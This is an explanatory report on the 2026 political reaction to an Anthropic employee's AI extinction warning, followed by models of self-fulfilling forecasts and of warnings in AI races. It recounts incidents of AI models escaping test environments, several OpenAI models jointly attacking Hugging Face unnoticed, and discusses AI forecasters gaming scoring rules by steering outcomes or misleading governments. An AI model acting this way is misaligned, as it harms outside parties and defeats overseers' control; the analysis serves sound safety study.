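Members of Congress began responding on 9 September. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". The Republican Ted Cruz, who usually stresses competition with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Courtney Rozen of Reuters described these and other statements as a response to Coxon that was broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from company staff.

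The posts' effect on legislation is much less clear. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's warning "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported, which would require developers to be able to shut their models down. On 4 August, five Democratic senators had pressed the administration about its oversight of frontier models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Senate majority leader John Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that this bill, which Thune was writing with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, might appear within a week.

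Cruz said that the bill would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which are different from the danger Coxon described. The posts may have sped up the bill. But OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, senators were still demanding answers about its models' July attack on another company, and elections were two months away. The order of events doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

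At a defence conference on 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the extinction warning as a "doom loop". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports his view that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. It also reports that the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Readers who discount Anthropic's warnings because of its interests have the same reason to discount Michael's dismissal a little.

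The White House had opposed AI regulation long before these events. On 4 September, four days before Coxon's post, President Trump deflected questions about safety and stressed the race with China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with it that weekend. The next day, in Ireland, Trump said people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force, as Stan (2026) reports in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*. On 14 September he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX".

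ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) presents those posts as a reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk, so any link to Coxon is indirect. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) points to a belief among Trump's Silicon Valley allies that the panic was manufactured. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, suggested on a podcast that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop". He also wrote that Anthropic should pause its share sale pending an investigation of the "whistleblower". The two positions are compatible, but calling for an investigation implies that Coxon's claims are worth checking.

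Discussion continued in Congress after Trump's posts. On the same day, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions. On 15 September, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

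### What the security-test incidents seemed to prove

Nearly everyone in this argument could cite the same events. In July 2026, several OpenAI models worked together to escape a secure test environment and attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff did not notice at the time. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models had broken out of tests and reached the internet without permission.

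Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that had made agreements to slow down more feasible. Marks stressed that models from several developers had hacked into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In his essay, Amodei worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet.

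In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport treats the incidents as evidence of negligence. He argues that OpenAI took a common kind of software agent, gave it dangerous tools, removed its restrictions and ran many copies with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. In his earlier essay, he mentions that OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents at work and found no serious incidents. On his account, more hacking is likely but extinction is unlikely.

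Anthropic's review of four of its own incidents gives some support to each side. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the company had told its models they were in a simulation when, through a human configuration error, they were connected to the internet. But the models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned behaviour. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Blocking internet access would have prevented the break-ins, but would not by itself have made the models more careful.

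The remaining disagreement is about the future. Newport thinks that current methods cannot lead to superintelligence, while Hubinger thinks that self-improving AI may get there soon. A break-in by today's models cannot show which of them is right. Wohlstetter's point about hindsight applies to the Hugging Face attack. It will look like an unmistakable signal if AI ever escapes control, but historians may attribute it to poor laboratory practice if AI never does.

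People who disagree about what the incidents mean can still want similar policies. Newport wants outside intervention because he thinks the companies are reckless, and he suggested that it might be Congress's turn to act. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups ask for binding safety standards and independent audits because they fear catastrophe (ARI, 2026). Careful testing and secure containment make sense on either view, but a ban on superintelligence makes much less sense to someone who thinks nobody knows how to build it.

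### How much the marketing explanation accounts for

People who call AI warnings marketing usually mean either that a company is advertising its product's power by calling it dangerous, or that established companies want regulations that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Vice President JD Vance hinted at the second motive in Paris in February 2025. David Sacks later accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fearmongering, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

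The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits the advertising version better than Coxon's posts do. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because, its executives said, it was too powerful. This was a safety measure, but it also made the product sound impressive. The warning quickly drew interest from the federal government, a very large potential customer. AP's *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO* reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei about Mythos on 17 April, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) mentions a move to give federal agencies access to it.

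An announcement can be good publicity and also true. Outsiders can test a claim that a model is good at hacking, unlike a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, confirms in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. A company that withholds a model also loses sales, at least for a time.

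When critics raised the charge again in September, an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and had been the first AI company to publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks. This shows that the company did not invent its concern just before selling shares. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff.

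The marketing explanation shows why companies might stress the power of future systems, and why a warning from a firm that keeps building them sounds like what Axios called "fear-based marketing". It explains Coxon's case less well. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he is not entirely disinterested, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. It also seems odd to try to attract investors by having a senior manager announce, weeks before a share sale, that the company has no plan for controlling the technology it hopes to build.

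Coxon also wrote that executives tend to soften their language in public and express more fear in private. If he is right, people exaggerating danger for publicity would probably do the opposite. Outsiders have only his word for this, though Axios' reporters say that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months. Hinton's estimates are also hard to attribute to marketing, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

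Trump expressed suspicion by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". But if strict rules would ruin the companies, asking for them is a poor way to capture a market. The charge of regulatory capture makes sense only if a company asks for rules that large companies can bear and small ones cannot. An audit requirement might protect Anthropic from new competitors, but a ban on improving models, which Coxon said might become necessary, would hurt Anthropic at least as much as anyone.

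Good evidence about a person's motives can help readers decide how much weight to give that person's testimony, but they can learn little from it about how dangerous AI is. Nolan points out that AI companies that want to sell shares to the public must describe their risks in a prospectus. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so it ought to be better evidence of what a company believes than a post on X. But lawyers also list remote risks there to protect the company, so even a paragraph about human extinction would not show how likely the directors think extinction is.

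## The mathematics of forecasts that affect what they predict

When people act on a warning, the probability it gave may stop being correct. Let p be the probability of harm that a forecaster publishes, and let the *response function* f(p) be the actual probability once people have responded. If f(0.3) = 0.2, for example, publishing a risk of 30% leads people to take precautions that leave a risk of 20%, so the forecast was ten percentage points too high. A public forecast is accurate only if p = f(p), and a value of p that satisfies this equation is a *fixed point*.

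### The proofs of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). Two papers from 1954 showed that this was too pessimistic. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) covers the price of a commodity, which depends partly on the price suppliers expect.

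Both papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. When the forecast is a single probability, a graph can replace the theorem. The graph has the published probability p on the horizontal axis and the actual probability f(p) on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve f cannot be below the diagonal when p is 0 or above it when p is 1, because every probability is between 0 and 1. If the curve is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the published probability at that point is an accurate forecast.

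The theorem proves that an accurate forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In more complicated settings, an accurate forecast may not exist. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

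### Two accurate warnings with opposite effects

Suppose a warning leads people to take precautions, so that when the published risk is p, the actual risk is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Each increase of ten percentage points in the published risk lowers the actual risk by five. An accurate forecast must satisfy p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so p is 0.4.

Now suppose a warning makes companies rush to build a dangerous technology before their rivals do, and f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Setting f(p) = p again gives p = 0.4.

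If publishing no forecast has the same effect as publishing a risk of zero, the 40% forecast lowered the risk from 60% to 40% in the precaution example and raised it from 20% to 40% in the rush example. Over many similar cases, harm would follow 40% of the time in both, so the two forecasters would have equally good records. To tell which of them had helped, we would need an estimate of the risk without the forecast.

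Palacio-Vera attributes the difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts to how people react to one another. A forecast of a traffic jam tends to defeat itself because drivers avoid a road they expect everyone else to take, whereas a forecast of a bank run tends to fulfil itself because depositors in a run copy one another.

The accurate forecast also depends on how much people believe it. If people in the precaution example believed the forecast less and reacted half as strongly, the response function would be 0.6 − 0.25p and the accurate forecast would be 48%. A forecaster who misjudges their own credibility will get the number wrong even if they understand the danger perfectly.

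A forecaster who doesn't know the response function might find the fixed point by trial and error. In the precaution example, suppose the forecaster first publishes 60%, the risk if nobody reacted. People take precautions and the risk falls to 30%. The forecaster then publishes 30%, people relax, and the risk rises to 45%. Publishing 45% brings it to 37.5%, and publishing 37.5% brings it to 41.25%. Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction. Readers may think the forecaster can't decide, even though the revisions are converging on the fixed point.

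In the rush example, a forecaster who starts at 20% would revise to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%. Each warning is more accurate than the last, and each raises the risk. The forecaster could easily think they were discovering a growing danger when their own warnings were causing it.

### When every forecast is wrong

Suppose a government will ban a dangerous kind of AI training only if the published risk estimate is at least 50%. The risk is 10% with the ban and 70% without it. A forecast of 70% triggers the ban and is therefore far too high, while a forecast of 10% leaves the training unregulated and is far too low. No other forecast would be accurate either, because the response function jumps from 70% to 10% at the 50% threshold and never meets the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting risk. A forecaster who kept replacing the last forecast with the risk it produced would alternate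 between 70% and 10% forever.

A forecaster who wants to prevent harm can publish any figure of 50% or more, which will trigger the ban. But that figure will overstate the risk by at least 40 points, and people may be less likely to believe the forecaster's next warning.

The jump can disappear if the forecaster is unsure where the government's threshold is. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by treating f(p) as the forecaster's belief after averaging over everything uncertain. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. Publishing 47.5% then has a 37.5% chance of causing the ban, and the average risk is 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.7, or 47.5%. This forecast is honest and consistent, but it is little use for planning because the risk will be either 10% or 70% once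 the government has decided.

A forecaster who faces the same situation many times can instead be right on average by choosing forecasts at random. In the ban example, the forecaster could publish 50% in a third of cases and 49.9% in the rest. The average forecast would be about 50%, and harm would occur in half of all cases. Perdomo proves a more general result: if outcomes have upper and lower limits, an algorithm can learn well-calibrated forecasts for any response function, however often the function jumps. The algorithm needs many rounds of publishing and observing, and the forecasts may have to be partly random. Calibration here is also weaker than it sounds, because anyone who looked separately at the cases with forecasts of 50% and 49.9% would find risks of 10% and 70%.

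### Choosing between two accurate forecasts

Other response functions have more than one fixed point. Suppose that publishing a risk of 50% or more causes a panic that raises the probability of harm to 95%, while publishing a lower figure leaves the probability at 20%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would then both be accurate.

A forecaster's choice between them might depend on how accuracy is measured. A common measure is the Brier score, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses for AI forecasting systems. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

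After a forecast of 20%, the squared error is 0.64 if the harm happens and 0.04 if it does not. The average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. After a forecast of 95%, the average is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025, or 0.0475. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does better by forecasting 95%, even though that forecast causes the panic that makes the harm likely.

The score favours predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good. An accurate forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is small when p is close to 0 or 1. If the calm outcome carried a risk of 2% instead of 20%, its expected error would be 0.0196, and the forecaster would score better by keeping everyone calm. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an extreme example in a warning about powerful AI forecasters: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

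Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother example, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted to them. The 60% forecast is a tipping point. If the newspaper published a slightly lower forecast and kept revising it, its forecasts would fall towards 10%, and if it published a slightly higher one they would rise towards 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected squared error of 0.09. The forecast with the lowest expected error, 0.054, is that a run is certain, even though this is inaccurate because a run would then have a probability of 94.6%.

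### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers call this subject *performative prediction*, after a paper of that name by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). In one of its examples, a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When predictions change outcomes in this way, companies usually retrain the model on new data. The paper examines when repeated retraining stops changing the model, and whether the resulting model is any good.

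A prediction that affects outcomes can be judged by two standards. It is *stable* if no other prediction would have fitted the resulting outcomes better. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest expected error when each possible prediction is scored against the outcomes it would lead to. For a single probability scored by squared error, the stable predictions are the fixed points.

In the rush example, the stable forecast is 40%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. The expected error for any published forecast p is 0.2 + 0.1p, so it is lowest, at 0.2, when the forecast is 0%. The actual risk would then be 20%. In the precaution example, the expected error is 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p², which is lowest at a forecast of 42.5%, when the actual risk is 38.75%. A forecaster trying to get the best score would therefore report no risk in the first example and slightly overstate the risk in the second.

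Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable prediction if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit change in the model. γ and β describe the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For the squared error of a single probability, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if any change in the published probability changes the actual probability by a smaller amount.

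The precaution and rush examples meet this condition because the actual probability moves half as far as the published one, so each revision halved the error. The ban with an uncertain threshold does not meet it, because near the fixed point of 47.5% the actual risk moves three times as far as the forecast. Someone who starts at 50% would revise to 40%, then 70%, then 10%, and then alternate between 70% and 10%. Repeated correction can therefore fail to find an accurate forecast even when one exists. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that training on data from several earlier rounds, instead of only the latest, makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

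Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that retraining can converge to the prediction with the highest expected error, although stable and optimal predictions are close together when people react weakly. Retraining does this, for instance, if a forecast of p leads to a risk of f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Repeated revision leads to the fixed point of 50%, where the forecast is accurate but no more informative about any one case than a coin flip. A forecast of 0% would have led to a risk of 10%, and a forecast of 100% to a risk of 90%. Outcomes would have been easier to predict in either case, and the forecast of 0% would also have prevented most of the harm.

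The table compares the accurate forecasts in these examples with the ones that would get the best expected Brier score.

| Example | Response function | Accurate forecast | Forecast with the best expected score | Actual risk after the best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | 0.6 − 0.5p | 40% | 42.5% | 38.75% |
| Rush | 0.2 + 0.5p | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Strong self-fulfilment | 0.1 + 0.8p | 50% | 0% or 100% | 10% or 90% |
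| Ban at a known threshold | 0.1 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.7 | None | 50% | 10% |
| Panic | 0.95 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.2 | 20% or 95% | 95% | 95% |

### Can better scoring rules fix this?

The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this guarantee fails once the forecast affects the event. For every strictly proper rule, there are response functions with a single fixed point where some inaccurate forecast scores better than the fixed point. If response functions are smooth and vary in a reasonably random way, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being accurate, leaving aside forecasts at the extremes such as 0% and 100%.

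They also show that, with two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probability is at most half the steepest slope of the response function. If a ten-point change in the forecast can move the actual risk by up to five points, the slope is 0.5 and the forecast can be wrong by up to 25 points. If it can move the risk by only a tenth of a point, the limit is half a point. The forecaster's influence therefore limits how much they can gain by misreporting. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear response functions, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

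For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, as long as somebody can put a limit on the forecaster's influence. But the stakes under such rules are very uneven. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for a small error near 67% and a few cents for the same error near 50%. When there are several fixed points, the rules still reward choosing the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

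Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as one with a ban and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that an accurate forecast then exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response to it. But the forecaster may still have a reason to lie. Hudson repeats an example in which one policy has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The forecaster is scored only on the policy that the government chooses, and the worse policy is easier to predict. The expected squared error of an honest forecast is 0.1875 for the worse policy and 0.25 for the better one. By claiming that the better policy has only a 20% chance, the forecaster gets the government to choose the worse one, and nobody discovers the lie because the better policy is never tried.

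Hudson's solution is to hire at least two forecasters and score each by how much they beat the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the government towards a predictable policy, because that makes forecasting easier for all of them. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for questions about advanced AI.

All these results concern forecasters who deliberately pursue the best score and understand their own influence. Few people who warn about AI fit that description. Most have never been formally scored, and they may care more about their reputation or about preventing harm. In a prediction market, many people bet on an event, and a trader with a small share can't move the price much. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when every trader's share is small, the market's forecast comes close to a fixed point.

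The results may apply better to AI forecasters, because developers can train a model on exactly such a score, but this depends on how the training works. If each update treats past outcomes as given, training does not directly reward the model for steering events. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a predictor *myopic* if it makes each prediction as good as possible instead of using early predictions to make later ones easier. Hudson warns that a model could still learn to steer events, for example if it searches through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or if developers repeatedly keep the models with the best records.

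### Forecasts that nobody sees

One way to remove the incentive is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes such a system for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Most of the time, people read the answer and the AI receives no score for it. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The AI therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and it gains nothing from making a self-fulfilling one.

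Hidden scoring would work well in the panic example. If saying nothing keeps people calm, the AI forecasts 20%, and the forecast remains accurate after publication. In the precaution example, the AI forecasts 60%, people read it, and the risk falls to 30%. The forecast is wrong by 30 points, but *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future dangers should want this kind of forecast. In the rush example, the AI forecasts 20%, and publishing that figure raises the risk to 30%. Hidden scoring removes the AI's reason to manipulate people, but its forecast can still do harm when they read it.

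Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the loss of accuracy by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A company earned its normal profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast profit if people did. A company that would normally earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, whereas a public forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate. The network's errors fell to zero when its forecasts stayed hidden, but not when they were public.

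Hiding forecasts also has practical drawbacks. Someone must be able to check the AI's answer without acting on it. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors have to try it even in the rounds when nobody sees the forecast. People also can't ask a second AI the same question when the first AI's answer is hidden, because the first AI might then predict how they will respond to the second AI's answer. The drawbacks could be much worse for forecasts of a catastrophe, because scoring a forecast of an AI takeover would mean withholding a possibly correct warning and waiting to see what happened.

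### Applying the results to a single AI event

A bank can learn from thousands of loans how its predictions affect borrowers, but anyone forecasting an AI takeover will see at most one outcome and cannot work out from it how the outcome depends on the forecast. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so methods that achieve it by publishing forecasts repeatedly offer little help. Forecasters can practise on smaller events, such as laws or new models, but people may respond very differently to a forecast of extinction.

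The response to a forecast is also unlikely to stay the same over time. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times leads to the same distribution of outcomes. But the audience for AI warnings changes, as the reaction to Coxon's posts showed, and each warning may affect how people hear the next one.

The models with a single p leave out much of what readers react to. If one well-known researcher publishes 10% and another publishes 50% in the same week, there is no single published probability to put into f. People also respond to a forecast's source and wording. A few officials or executives may make the decisive choice, so a small change in the forecast could make the response jump, whereas the 1954 proofs assume the response is continuous.

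Scoring does not work for forecasts of extinction. Forecasters can collect a reward only if people survive, and in that case the best score goes to whoever gave extinction a probability of zero. Forecasters who care about rewards therefore have an incentive to understate the risk.

Rough knowledge of the response function is still useful. Someone whose forecasts hardly affect anyone can ignore most of these problems and report what they believe. The head of an AI company or a government cannot, because their forecasts may change budgets and laws. Before publishing, they need to judge whether people are more likely to take precautions or to rush. A warning will reduce the danger if a higher published risk always leads to more precautions, and increase it if a higher published risk always leads to more of a rush, whether or not the warning is accurate.

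## How warnings affect competition between AI companies and between states

When a company warns that its own AI model has a dangerous ability, it also hints that it may be ahead of its competitors. Software makers and officials can use the warning to take precautions, but competitors may be more interested in the hint of progress and speed up their own research.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people learned that widely used software had serious flaws and that Anthropic had built a model that could find them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from that announcement and presents a mathematical model of when warnings make competitors speed up, and whether those warnings still do more good than harm.

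### Ding's model of a warning and a rival

The model has two companies, a sender and a rival. The sender has tested its own AI for a dangerous ability and knows whether the test found evidence of danger, whether its research is at an advanced stage, and how much it would cost to publish the evidence. That cost covers work such as checking the finding and removing details that would help attackers. The rival knows only how common each situation is.

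If the sender has evidence of danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. It cannot fake a warning, because outsiders can verify the evidence. After a warning, defenders such as software maintainers take precautions. The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for instance by bringing forward a training run. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning lets the rival guess, but not know, how advanced the sender is.

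The table gives the symbols and some invented values. The amounts of money could be in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of companies with a dangerous finding whose research is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Probability that the sender is advanced at which accelerating starts to pay for the rival | 0.5 |
| K_H | Loss to an advanced sender if the rival accelerates | 2 |
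| K_L | Loss to a less advanced sender if the rival accelerates | 1 |
| C | Highest possible cost of publishing; every cost from 0 to C is equally likely | 10 |
| b | Sender's benefit from publishing, before any costs | 2, then 3 |
| x | Rival's chance of accelerating after a warning | Depends on the rest |

For example, u would be 0.5 if accelerating always meant a loss of 5 for the rival, but brought a gain of 10 only when the sender was advanced. The loss includes the rival's own exposure to an accident, which is higher once it knows the danger is real. So the rival takes the danger seriously, and accelerates only if the expected commercial gain exceeds the loss.

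An advanced sender has a more valuable lead to protect, so it loses more when its rival accelerates. It publishes only if b exceeds the cost of publishing plus its expected loss, which is K_H multiplied by x. A less advanced sender follows the same rule, with K_L in place of K_H.

Suppose first that b is 2. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of company would publish whenever publishing cost less than 2, which is 20% of the time. A warning would then have a 60% chance of coming from an advanced company, and the rival would want to accelerate. But if the rival always accelerated, this would cancel an advanced company's benefit of 2 from publishing. Only less advanced companies would then publish, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

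In *equilibrium*, where neither company can do better by changing its own behaviour, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. An advanced sender then expects to lose 1 and publishes if the cost is below 1, which happens 10% of the time. A less advanced sender expects to lose 0.5 and publishes 15% of the time. Among 100 companies with dangerous findings, 6 of the 60 advanced ones and 6 of the 40 less advanced ones publish. A warning is equally likely to come from either group, so the rival gains nothing on average by accelerating more or less often.

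Now suppose a government pays companies to report dangers, which raises b to 3. If the rival still accelerated half the time, 12 advanced companies and 10 others would publish. A warning would then have a 55% chance of coming from an advanced company, so the rival would accelerate more often. The new equilibrium is at x = 0.75, where 9 companies of each kind publish.

Ding proves that x equals b divided by a threshold, b†, as long as q is greater than u and b is below the threshold:

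b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4

So x is 2/4 when b is 2 and 3/4 when b is 3. If b is 4 or more, the rival accelerates after every warning. If q were no greater than u, warnings would never make the rival accelerate.

The payment increases the number of warnings from 12 to 18 per 100 dangerous findings, but it also raises the average number of accelerations from 6 to 13.5. The rival's belief that the sender is advanced stays at 50%. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or what kind of company published them, would not notice that the payment had more than doubled accelerations.

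The belief stays at exactly 50% because the model has one rival with one threshold. If rivals' costs differ, the payment raises the belief somewhat. The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead.

### When warnings still reduce accidents

An AI accident can harm the sender too, and this leads to a more reassuring theorem. If the sender publishes only to prompt precautions against an accident, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of one, even though some warnings make the rival accelerate. The sender has to pay to publish and may lose part of its lead, so it would not publish if it expected the rival's acceleration to add more risk than the precautions removed.

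Subsidies can undo this result because they give the sender another reason to publish. Suppose precautions lower the chance of an accident by three percentage points and acceleration raises it by five. A warning reduces the risk on average only if the rival's chance of accelerating is below 60%. On average, each warning lowers the risk by half a point when b is 2 but raises it by three-quarters of a point when b is 3. A small subsidy can still help by getting companies to publish findings they would otherwise have withheld. With these numbers, the risk is lowest when b is 1.2, at which point the rival accelerates after 30% of warnings.

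Publicity has the same effect as a subsidy, so in this model a company's motives affect whether its warning is beneficial. A company that warns mainly to impress customers could cause more danger than it prevents, even if the warning is true. The theorem also fails if the rival's acceleration endangers outsiders whose losses the warning company ignores.

Confidential reports to defenders can make rivals less likely to accelerate in response to warnings. In a numerical example by Ding, companies could report either publicly or through a confidential channel that reached fewer defenders and never leaked. Adding this channel cut the rival's chance of accelerating after a public warning from 61% to 8% and made the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. If the rival accelerated after more than 8% of public warnings, every advanced company would report confidentially, and public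 warnings would no longer indicate progress that the rival would want to match.

### Rivals who suspect exaggeration

Ding's rival never doubts the danger, but *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines a rival that suspects a warning is a trick to slow it down. In its model, two companies each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

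Two competing AI companies may each require so much evidence before acting, for fear of falling behind, that even a compelling warning does not lead to joint action. A company that shares only its most alarming evidence can make this problem worse, because its rival learns to distrust whatever it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

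Independent testers who confirm a danger could persuade a suspicious rival to take precautions. But they would not remove the incentive to accelerate in Ding's model, where the evidence is already beyond doubt. A rival close to finding the same danger by itself is probably also close behind in its research, so the most credible warnings may go to the competitors best placed to catch up.

### Why a limited disaster might not stop a race

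Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a limited AI disaster would not succeed where warnings fail, contrary to what some people expect. In Tan's model, two sides compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy it takes the whole prize if it is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the AI has a 60% chance of being safe. Each side would lose 200 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 200) − 10, or −30 on average. Letting the other side go first is worth −0.4 × 200, or −80. Each side therefore prefers to deploy, even though it expects a loss. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000, the two figures would be −750 and −800, so going first would still be better by 50. The size of that loss doesn't affect the choice because each side suffers it whoever goes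 first.

Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the example, a disaster could convince both sides that the loss from a catastrophe would be 2,000 instead of 200 without changing what either of them does. But it might also lower their estimate of how likely the AI is to be safe. If that estimate fell from 60% to 10%, the expected prize would be 10, which only covers the cost of deployment, so neither side would gain by going first.

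The conclusion also depends on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other will deploy. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than −30. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts this situation with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. So whether a warning of greater danger prevents a race may depend on whether each side expects the other to hold back.

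A warning can make a company more eager to race if it trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. Suppose it gives its own AI a 60% chance of being safe and the rival's only 50%. Going first then reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a warning raises the company's estimate of the loss from a catastrophe from 200 to 2,000, the value of that reduction rises from 20 to 200. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Jacob Coxon attributed much the same attitude to his colleagues at Anthropic.

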